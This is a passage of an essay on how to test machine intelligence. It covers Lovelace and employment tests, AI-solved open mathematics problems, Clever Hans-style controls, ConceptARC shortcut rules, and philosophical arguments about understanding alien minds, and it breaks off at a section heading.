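Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test. Anyone able to build the machine could, with enough time, explain its output, and for a learning system they could deduce what data it must have learned from. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests that generative models come closer to passing because no expert is behind what they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the test never specifies how detailed an explanation must be, which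 leaves room for both views. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 and not 3.17, so a builder held to that standard would fail even with an ordinary program. But if "it took the input, processed it and gave an answer" is enough, neither machines nor people can pass.

In *Thinking Machines?*, a 2020 Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord said he expected the builders of neural networks to argue that their systems pass the test because they are black boxes. He rejected that argument in the case of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. People can define perfect play in Go, he said, so they know what the program is approximating even if they can't follow how. He said a good novel would impress him if he could verify that nobody had stored the novel, or passages of it, in the machine.

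This reply stops a program from passing merely because it is obscure, but it adds the condition that people have no algorithm for the task. It also requires someone to judge the novel. Checking for stored passages has become much harder now that language models learn from much of what people have written.

### Stories to order

Riedl's test drops the requirement that nobody can explain the machine. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. In his example, the machine has to write a story that includes a romance between a boy and a girl, the boy's abduction by aliens, and a talking cat that helps the girl to save the world. The machine passes if the evaluator accepts the result as a story that meets every constraint. The story doesn't have to be beautiful or better than an unskilled amateur could write. A referee who is an expert in that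 type of artefact can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

Each evaluator starts with a test that has one constraint and adds another for each new test until the machine fails. The machine's score is the number of the first test it fails, averaged over all evaluators. A machine that first fails three evaluators on their fourth, sixth and eighth tests scores 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but that would be 5. He sets no threshold for intelligence, so the score is only useful for comparing machines.

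People can follow this test easily, because the evaluator reads the story and checks whether it includes a cat. The scale is much weaker, because "include a cat" and "avoid the letter e" each count as one constraint, and Riedl left measuring their difficulty to future work. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also lists the amount of human labour as a drawback.

The referee's veto limits what the test can measure. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard as meeting the constraints no worse than an average person would. Meeting that standard is reasonable evidence of human-level ability, and no story generator could do it in 2014. Today's language models write the talking-cat story in seconds, and the referee would have to veto many of the demands that could still distinguish between them. An evaluator also cannot ask for anything that requires a concept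 no human has, because Riedl equates the possible constraints with the concepts a human mind can express.

### Work that a client would accept

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the *employment test* in 2005. He argued that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and that the fraction they can do acceptably measures their progress. His lecture slides present the test alongside Turing's and list sample occupations, including receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the employment test more demanding than a test that requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

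Paid work has an advantage over the Lovelace tests as a test of machine intelligence, because employers already have reasons to distinguish good work from bad. But a job is a bundle of tasks that suits a person. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did. The automatic telephone exchange replaced operators without being able to hold a conversation. So a machine can make an occupation unnecessary without having its workers' abilities. It is also possible that a machine with remarkable abilities would fit no existing occupation.

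*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Graders compare the agent's work with the professional's, judging as a client would. The score is the percentage of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

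That is a rise of more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. With its provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra won every hidden game in ARC-AGI-3, yet its freelance work matched a professional's only about a fifth of the time. Learning the rules of a small game quickly is evidently not enough to deliver finished work to a customer. The two results don't show which other abilities the work requires, since a project can fail because of one bad drawing or one missing file.

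The test counts a project as a success if a human client would accept the work, which makes the result easy to understand. The client doesn't have to know how the agent produced the work. But clients can judge only what they notice, so they may accept a polished product with a hidden fault or reject a sound one in an unfamiliar style. A project also earns the same credit whether the agent equalled the professional or did far better, so a score of 100% would show that agents can satisfy clients who hire people for such work, but not how much better than those people the agents were.

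### Unsolved mathematics as a test

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no such ceiling. Its answer can't have been copied into the training data, because no one has it, and a correct proof counts no matter how unlike a person its author is. C-test ONE also contains problems that no model solved, but their composer knew the rules. With an open problem, the examiner doesn't know the answer and may not know whether anyone could find it.

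In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results in areas including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The text the model needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol.

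OpenAI then ran a far larger trial. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts, organised into 372 groups according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those posed.

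This percentage counts partial progress along with full solutions, so it isn't a success rate in the usual sense. The other 91% is even harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the ability or needed more than one attempt, or some of the problems may have no solution of the kind requested. If the problems had known answers, an examiner could at least rule out the last explanation.

Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Three out of 722 is a small fraction, but a count made after one day is only a minimum. How much an error matters for a score depends on how many manuscripts build on one another, as these did.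 *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

The most famous result had come a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it doesn't always, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them worked throughout.

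The proof doesn't show which part of the thinking was the agents' own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried a human strategy through to the end, which is still a great feat. If OpenAI is right, the agents' success is also evidence that machines can choose a promising strategy for a problem that no one had been able to solve. To decide between these accounts, an examiner would need a record of what the agents received and when.

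### Whether a solution shows understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign it, and it had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* connects the declaration with mathematicians' growing alarm about the technology industry.

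The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems, but they object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. According to an account in the Chinese business press, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the declaration describes problem-solving as a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. Famous problems serve as landmarks because someone who solves one has usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the idea until students can learn it, which may take decades. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also complain that hurried announcements leave too little time to identify what is new in a proof and credit earlier work.

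Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes an experience that illustrates the value of an unsolved problem. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, which is all a benchmark would have recorded. But he noticed that if you start with a sequence of nth powers and repeatedly take the differences between neighbouring terms, you eventually reach a constant. For the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, the first differences are 7, 19, 37, 61, the second are 12, 18, 24, and the third are 6, 6.

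The declaration is mainly about what is good for mathematics, but it also contains an argument about construct validity. Solving a hard problem has been a good sign of understanding in people, because a person can't try millions of approaches and usually needs an insight to succeed. Ten thousand agents can try a great many approaches, so a solution may be weaker evidence of insight when it comes from machines.

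There is still a good case for counting the solutions as evidence of intelligence. A proof is direct evidence of the ability to find proofs, however the machine found it. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success in achieving goals, so on their definition that ability matters in itself. Brute force is also unlikely to explain results across many fields, because the number of possible arguments grows so quickly with length that even 10,000 agents can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Something has to guide the search towards promising ones. Shieber used the same reasoning against Block's table of conversations.

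Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in one of the responses published by Proofs and Prompts that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise require many mathematicians working together. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares the medallists' concern with the loss of browsing in libraries, where readers often found something better beside the book they had come for.

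Nguyen's example supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. Many people each understood part of the classification, so the understanding existed before anyone tried to gather it. With a machine's proof, people may have to develop that understanding afterwards. This is a reason to ask separately whether the machine can solve the problem, which the proof settles, and whether anyone has learned why the result is true.

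### Difficulty, repetition and the choice of goals

Mathematicians often judge an open problem by how long it has been open and who has failed to solve it. This is also a human failure rate, and a poor one, since a problem may have stayed open because hardly anyone tried it. A count of problems, such as 372, gives a minor question the same weight as a famous conjecture. A cost of $200 per problem is a limited measure too, because it describes one model at one company's prices, and both change within months. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index figure of 41.3% is a share of a particular collection of projects, so scoring twice as high as another model doesn't mean a model is twice as capable.

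An open problem can also be used as a test only once. After a solution is published, later models may learn it in training, and an examiner can't tell whether they would have found it themselves. Two models can compete on the same problem only if both try it before either result is public. TechSpot reports that researchers have objected to OpenAI keeping its model closed. While the model stays private, outsiders can't repeat the October trial, even on the problems it left unsolved. Freelance projects are easier to reuse, as the scores for several models show, but only while the finished work stays out of the training data.

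People chose the goals in nearly all of these tests. OpenAI's staff selected the 4,000 problems, and clients wrote the freelance briefs. The exception is the original Lovelace test, which accepts any output that the system's designers can't explain, though even there Bringsjord said he would look for a novel "of the right type". A system with alien goals might ignore the listed problems and develop a theory of objects that no mathematician had thought to study. The theory would not add to the count of 372, and mathematicians would have to understand it before they could judge whether it should.

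## Ruling out other explanations for a good score

A correct proof shows that a machine can prove that theorem, but most test scores matter because examiners take them as evidence of an ability that will also appear outside the test. An examinee without that ability may still score well by memorising the answers, picking up a cue from the examiner, or finding a pattern in the questions that predicts the right answers.

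Psychologists distinguish an examinee's *performance* on a particular occasion from their underlying *competence*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the terms in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject but panic and perform badly.

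A model's score on a test doesn't always reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when prompted to avoid logical reasoning.

The strength of a score as evidence for an ability, compared with a rival explanation, is a ratio:

P(score | ability) / P(score | rival)

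If the rival explanation would produce the same score, the ratio is 1, and even a high score isn't evidence for the ability over the rival. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. The examiner needs a *control*, a condition in which the ability and the rival predict different results.

### What Clever Hans was doing

Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to add, read, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. He answered by tapping a hoof. Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged no admission and Hans also answered questions from other people. In September 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trick. *Clever Hans* (1907), by Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's success.

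Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that none of the people present could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner didn't. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. A horse that could read and add would have done about equally well in both conditions.

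Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he couldn't. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been much less clear because Hans kept trying to peer round them. In 39 of those 108 tests, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of the 39. Von Osten counted these uncertain tests as "unseen", which would suggest that Hans didn't need to see the questioner.

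Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to observe the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. The questioner could even stand with his back to the horse, since the cue came from the head and not the face. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Another 25 such tests gave similar results.

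Von Osten had run controls too. He believed that Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their minds. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten thought he was blocking the sound, and all 28 right when he thought he was letting it through. But Pfungst got correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked, and also when he didn't ask the question even in his mind. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. An experimenter who knows which result a theory predicts can produce that result without meaning to.

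Hans's remarkable ability was noticing head movements, rather than counting. People who didn't know about the movements never noticed Pfungst making them, however closely they watched. Researchers still don't always take the precautions that Pfungst's work inspired. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained of reviewing yet another animal study in which one person set up each choice, watched the animal make it and recorded the result.

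### The helper and the hinderer

One control can also overturn the conclusion drawn from another. In 2007 the psychologist J. K. Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer individuals who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper. The team also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

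In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but not after being hindered. When the group varied the bouncing, infants tended to choose the character from the scene in which the climber bounced. When it bounced in both scenes, they chose each character about half the time. Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's scenes had made it harder for infants to see that the climber had a goal. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

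The replication is strong evidence against the 2007 result, but infants might still tell helping from hindering without reaching for either character.

### Six principles for examining alien intelligences

The developmental psychologist Michael Frank proposed using the methods of this research on language models. In his essay *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, he compares a psychologist who studies infants to a scientist making first contact with aliens. Neither can assume that the infant or alien has adult human concepts or will understand instructions, so both have to learn what it knows by changing the situation and observing what it does.

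The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, developed this into six principles, which she first presented in a 2025 lecture:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in others. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
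3. Vary the items in ways that shouldn't matter to an examinee with the ability.
4. Investigate the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

Mitchell considers the second the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. Psychologists routinely test each other's explanations, as they did in the long argument over the infants, but AI researchers rarely do. One reason is that AI conferences reward novelty, so a researcher gains little by repeating someone else's test with one thing changed.

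### A test that was supposed to require understanding

AI researchers have sometimes tried to build the control into the test items. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the imitation game. Each item comes in two versions. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, vocabulary and grammar should give few clues to the right answer, so a system should have to rely on knowing how objects fit into containers.

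In the 2016 competition, the winning program scored 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models answered around 90% of the original items correctly. These models had learned to predict words from a vast amount of text, and some had also trained on thousands of similar puzzles, but their developers had not given them an explicit theory of objects and containers.

The challenge rested on the assumption that no method without common sense could solve the items. In 2011 nobody could test this assumption on a large language model. When these models later succeeded, their score could mean either that they had acquired some common sense from text or that the items had never required it.

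### Familiar problems in unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers applied Mitchell's third principle to separate such explanations in a dispute over analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the examinee has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the model relied on having seen the normal alphabet so often. To test this, they created alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols, and printed the relevant one above each problem. If b and u have swapped places, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e.

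Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the strange ones. People and models both did badly on harder problems, and the contrast between them shrank. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the task, and found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet.

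A second experiment used grids of digits with one entry missing, normally at the bottom right. GPT-4 solved 81% of these and people solved 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or to people, so the model's difficulty wasn't with unfamiliar material in general.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed a different explanation for the failures with strange alphabets. Using such an alphabet requires counting along a list to find each letter's position, and language models of the time counted badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

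This supports their explanation, but some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning. They told the model without code to give only the answer, while the model with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Either way, the original failures were weak evidence that GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy.

Newer models have made the dispute largely out of date. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

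| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' study, people scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 doesn't need the normal alphabet, though GLM-5.3 still struggles without it. The high scores could still reflect prior exposure, because Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet that had been public since at least 2024 and may have been in the models' training data. Drawing a new alphabet at random for each problem would be an easy way to test this.

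### Right answers from unintended rules

An examiner can also ask the examinee what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, each testing one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The team asked three models from 2025 to complete 480 test grids and state the rule they had used. It then classified each rule as the one the designers intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect.

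In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common values, sorted them and took the second smallest. It could sort colours because the models received each one as an arbitrary number. Claude's rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, so a test that scored only the answer would have credited it with grasping the idea of a middle.

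With text input and access to code, o3 completed 76% of the grids correctly, slightly more than the 73% people completed in an earlier study. But for about 27% of its correct answers, the rule o3 gave was incorrect or unintended. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

People gave the intended rule for about 91% of their correct answers, but that figure leaves out the roughly 19% of correct answers where the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those counted against them, the figure would be about 74%, almost the same as o3's. People had also seen colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't use shortcuts based on the numbers. The models more often wrote about cells, rows and values, while people more often wrote about objects and shapes, which is further evidence of a difference between them.

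A model may state a rule that it didn't use to produce its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the completed grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, including cases where the grid was wrong. That makes the rules useful evidence, though a rule made up afterwards to fit the answer would match too. The rules also varied between attempts, and only a little over half of the puzzles had rules that were classified the same way in all three runs.

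Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models by requiring them to use each rule repeatedly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, and evaluated models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.5% of the grids correctly, but every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either found the general rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely, the two figures would be about the same. The gap could come from shortcuts that work only on some grids, or from mistakes in applying a correct rule.

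The team also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These formed clear groups, based mostly on what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, and less on the concepts the designers had in mind.

### When failure or strangeness misleads

Such a difference isn't a defect if the method works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence even when it works. A model that learns a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person uses that procedure, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums, as Block's machine looks up conversations, fails on any sum it hasn't stored.

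By that standard, the label "unintended" in the ConceptARC study isn't enough to show a lack of competence. The examiner would have to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the rule still works. Renumbering the colours would break Claude's rule for the middle of the row and leave the intended one intact. But an examinee that has only ever received numbers can't know that the numbers are arbitrary unless the examples or instructions make this clear.

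Millière and Rathkopf describe a second error, *auxiliary oversight*, which is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. A model may fail because the task also demands something else. For example, a small language model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose "Every child have studied", even though it assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied". It can track the grammar but struggles to answer questions about it. In another case, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instruction and practice. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

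A model may also fail a test because it was given too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a puzzle, descended from the Winograd schemas, about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was "too big". An experimental model favoured "jars" when it used only a few internal processing steps, but correctly favoured "glow sticks" when it used more. An examiner who had tested only the first setting would have attributed the wrong answer to a lack of common sense.

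Infants provide the classic example. Because infants younger than about nine months don't search for hidden objects, Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that infants may know this but forget the object or be unable to coordinate the search. Beger and colleagues found something similar when they showed the models pictures of the grids instead of numbers. o3 completed only 29% of the grids but stated the intended rule for 40%, while Gemini completed 6% and stated the rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so their answers alone made them look worse at abstract reasoning than they were.

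Excuses for failure need testing as much as explanations of success do. Otherwise a defender could blame any wrong answer on the format, and no result would count as evidence against the ability. If a proposed obstacle caused the failure, performance should recover when the examiner removes that obstacle and nothing else. Webb and colleagues attempted such a test in their experiment with code. Looking inside the model can also help, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may find information there that the model doesn't use.

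### The explanations nobody has thought of

These methods can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought to test. One of Hans's supporters, a Mr Schillings, tested whether the horse was responding to visible signals. He made various movements to distract the horse, saw no effect and concluded that it wasn't using visual signs, but he had tried the wrong movements. Hamlin's team tested for a preference for upward motion but not for a preference for bouncing. Levesque designed his items to defeat the word-counting programs of 2011, not the language models that came later.

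Some controls rule out many explanations at once. When nobody could see the card, Hans lost every cue that depended on someone knowing the answer, and Pfungst could get this result without knowing about the head movements. Newly generated puzzles rule out memorised answers without anyone having to find them in the training data. But even to design these controls, an examiner has to suspect where the help might come from. Pfungst could draw on what people knew about horses, including circus horses that respond to small gestures. An examiner knows much less about an unfamiliar kind of mind, and can't design a control for a strategy that relies on a concept no person could state.

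## Whether humans could understand an alien mind

It isn't obvious that any mind could have a concept that no person could state. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this long before language models existed, using talking lions and visitors from other planets as examples. Their arguments bear on what an examiner could learn about a mind very different from our own.

### Wittgenstein's lion

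Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gave no explicit argument for the remark, and Sandis (2025) calls its reception "incredibly muddled" in *Understanding the Lion for Real*.

Baron (2006), in *If a lion could talk*, explains that Wittgenstein's remark about the lion rests on the idea that speaking is part of a way of life. People use language to tell stories and to give orders, and a listener who can't tell which is going on hasn't understood, even if she knows every word. On this reading, Wittgenstein thought we wouldn't understand a lion even if it spoke perfect English, because understanding a speaker requires familiarity with the life in which the words are used, and a lion's life is too foreign to us.

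Shortly before his remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still can't understand its people. He adds that this isn't because the traveller doesn't know what they are silently saying to themselves. Reading the lion's thoughts would therefore not help, because they would be as puzzling as its speech.

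Many critics reply that people who watch lions do learn what they are communicating. This counts against the second premise, since lions also hunt, play and look after their young. The conclusion may also be too strong, because a traveller who stays in a strange country for years usually comes to understand it. The argument gives good reason to think that shared words aren't enough for understanding, but little reason to think that we could never understand a lion. A language model has far more of our words than the lion but shares even less of our life, so an examiner could understand every sentence it writes and still misjudge what it is using those sentences to do.

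### Davidson and the untranslatable language

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) rejected the idea of a completely foreign way of thinking. He discussed the common view that people, cultures or periods organise experience with different systems of concepts, so that what is real in one system may not be real in another. He assumed that two speakers share a system if their languages can be translated into each other, so an alien system would be one whose language we couldn't translate.

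There is a quick argument against such a language. Any evidence that we can't interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believed the conclusion but thought this argument merely made translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To recognise an untranslatable language, we would need some other sign that it was a language.
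2. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
3. Organising something means arranging the things in it, and we have to pick those things out with concepts we already have. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself.
4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien system would therefore be a set of sentences that are largely true but that we can't translate.
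5. We don't understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true except by way of translation.
6. So we can make no sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable.

Step 5 draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for English has to imply that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A theory of truth for German, written in English, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English.

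Davidson then considered languages that we could translate only in part. If a friend sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently. We decide by assuming that he is right about most things. Without that assumption we couldn't begin, because we need to know what people believe to work out what they mean, and vice versa. We can therefore identify disagreements only against a background of agreement, and we never have to conclude from the evidence that a difference lies in someone's concepts instead of their beliefs. Davidson concluded that we could never judge that others had concepts *radically* different from our own.

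One might try to use an intermediary to identify a language that we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

Step 5 is open to doubt. Because engineers' bridges stand, a child can have good reason to believe that most of what engineers say to one another is true, even if the child can't translate what they say. Davidson could answer that the child shares a great deal with the engineers and could learn the rest. That is a fair answer for engineers, but it assumes that the learner is capable of learning the rest.

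Davidson's argument is about languages, and a machine can win at chess without saying anything. He thought that we probably can't attribute complex beliefs to a speaker whose words we can't translate, but an examiner can count a chess program's wins without attributing any beliefs to it. He also accepted that translation can fail locally, since one language may have a simple term for a group of things that no term in another language picks out. So his argument is consistent with a mind that shares most of our concepts and has some that we lack.

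### Minsky and the ideas that every problem solver needs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected people to be able to converse with aliens who were willing to cooperate. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) gives two reasons. The first, which he called *economics*, is that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage them. A scene with 50 features, for example, has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features. Dividing the scene into objects lets a mind learn from experience, which it could not do if it remembered only whole scenes, because it would never see the same one twice.

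The other reason is *sparseness*. Minds develop by searching through possible ideas, starting with simple ones, and some useful ideas have no alternatives that are nearly as simple. If both premises hold, different minds will find the same ideas and can use them to communicate.

Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest Turing machines, which are sets of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and ran the first few thousand. Some stopped at once, many erased their input and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

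Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 plus 5 would equal 3, so adding sheep to a flock could make it smaller. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or vastly more complicated.

He called his arguments "very weak". They might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when it still focuses on survival and controlling its surroundings, and might not hold for beings far more advanced than we are. Sparseness must also fail for complicated ideas, because they can vary in many ways.

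The experiment is also limited because the order of a search from simple to complex depends on the notation. Minsky and Bobrow looked at a few thousand machines in one notation. Counting would probably turn up early in most others, but Minsky only suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals. A neural network also doesn't necessarily learn in this order, since training adjusts a huge number of values together instead of trying the shortest program first.

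The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is much less hopeful. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. That includes the weather, which he is willing to call an alien intelligence. But its computations may be so different from ours that we can't find a way to translate them into human terms. Minsky would not have counted the weather as intelligent, because it doesn't solve the kinds of problems that we think require intelligence. The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence", and Wolfram's principle is a conjecture. Still, his argument shows that Minsky needed to assume that different minds face similar problems, because otherwise two equally powerful minds may have few ideas in common.

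Park (2026) argues in *What Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence Can Teach Us About ASI Benchmarks* that designers of AI tests, like designers of messages to extraterrestrials, have to decide what they can take for granted. The team behind the Voyager Golden Record, a disc carried by two space probes, avoided arrows in its diagrams because arrows rely on human assumptions about direction and movement. An examinee may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the designer failed to communicate the task. Park recommends stating the knowledge a test assumes, supplying it with the test, and trying the test on very different solvers, such as agents that perceive without vision. If only one narrow kind of solver succeeds, the test probably contains hidden assumptions. An examiner still has to express the supplied knowledge in some form, and if Minsky is right, arithmetic is the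 safest place to start.

### Distinctions without a human concept

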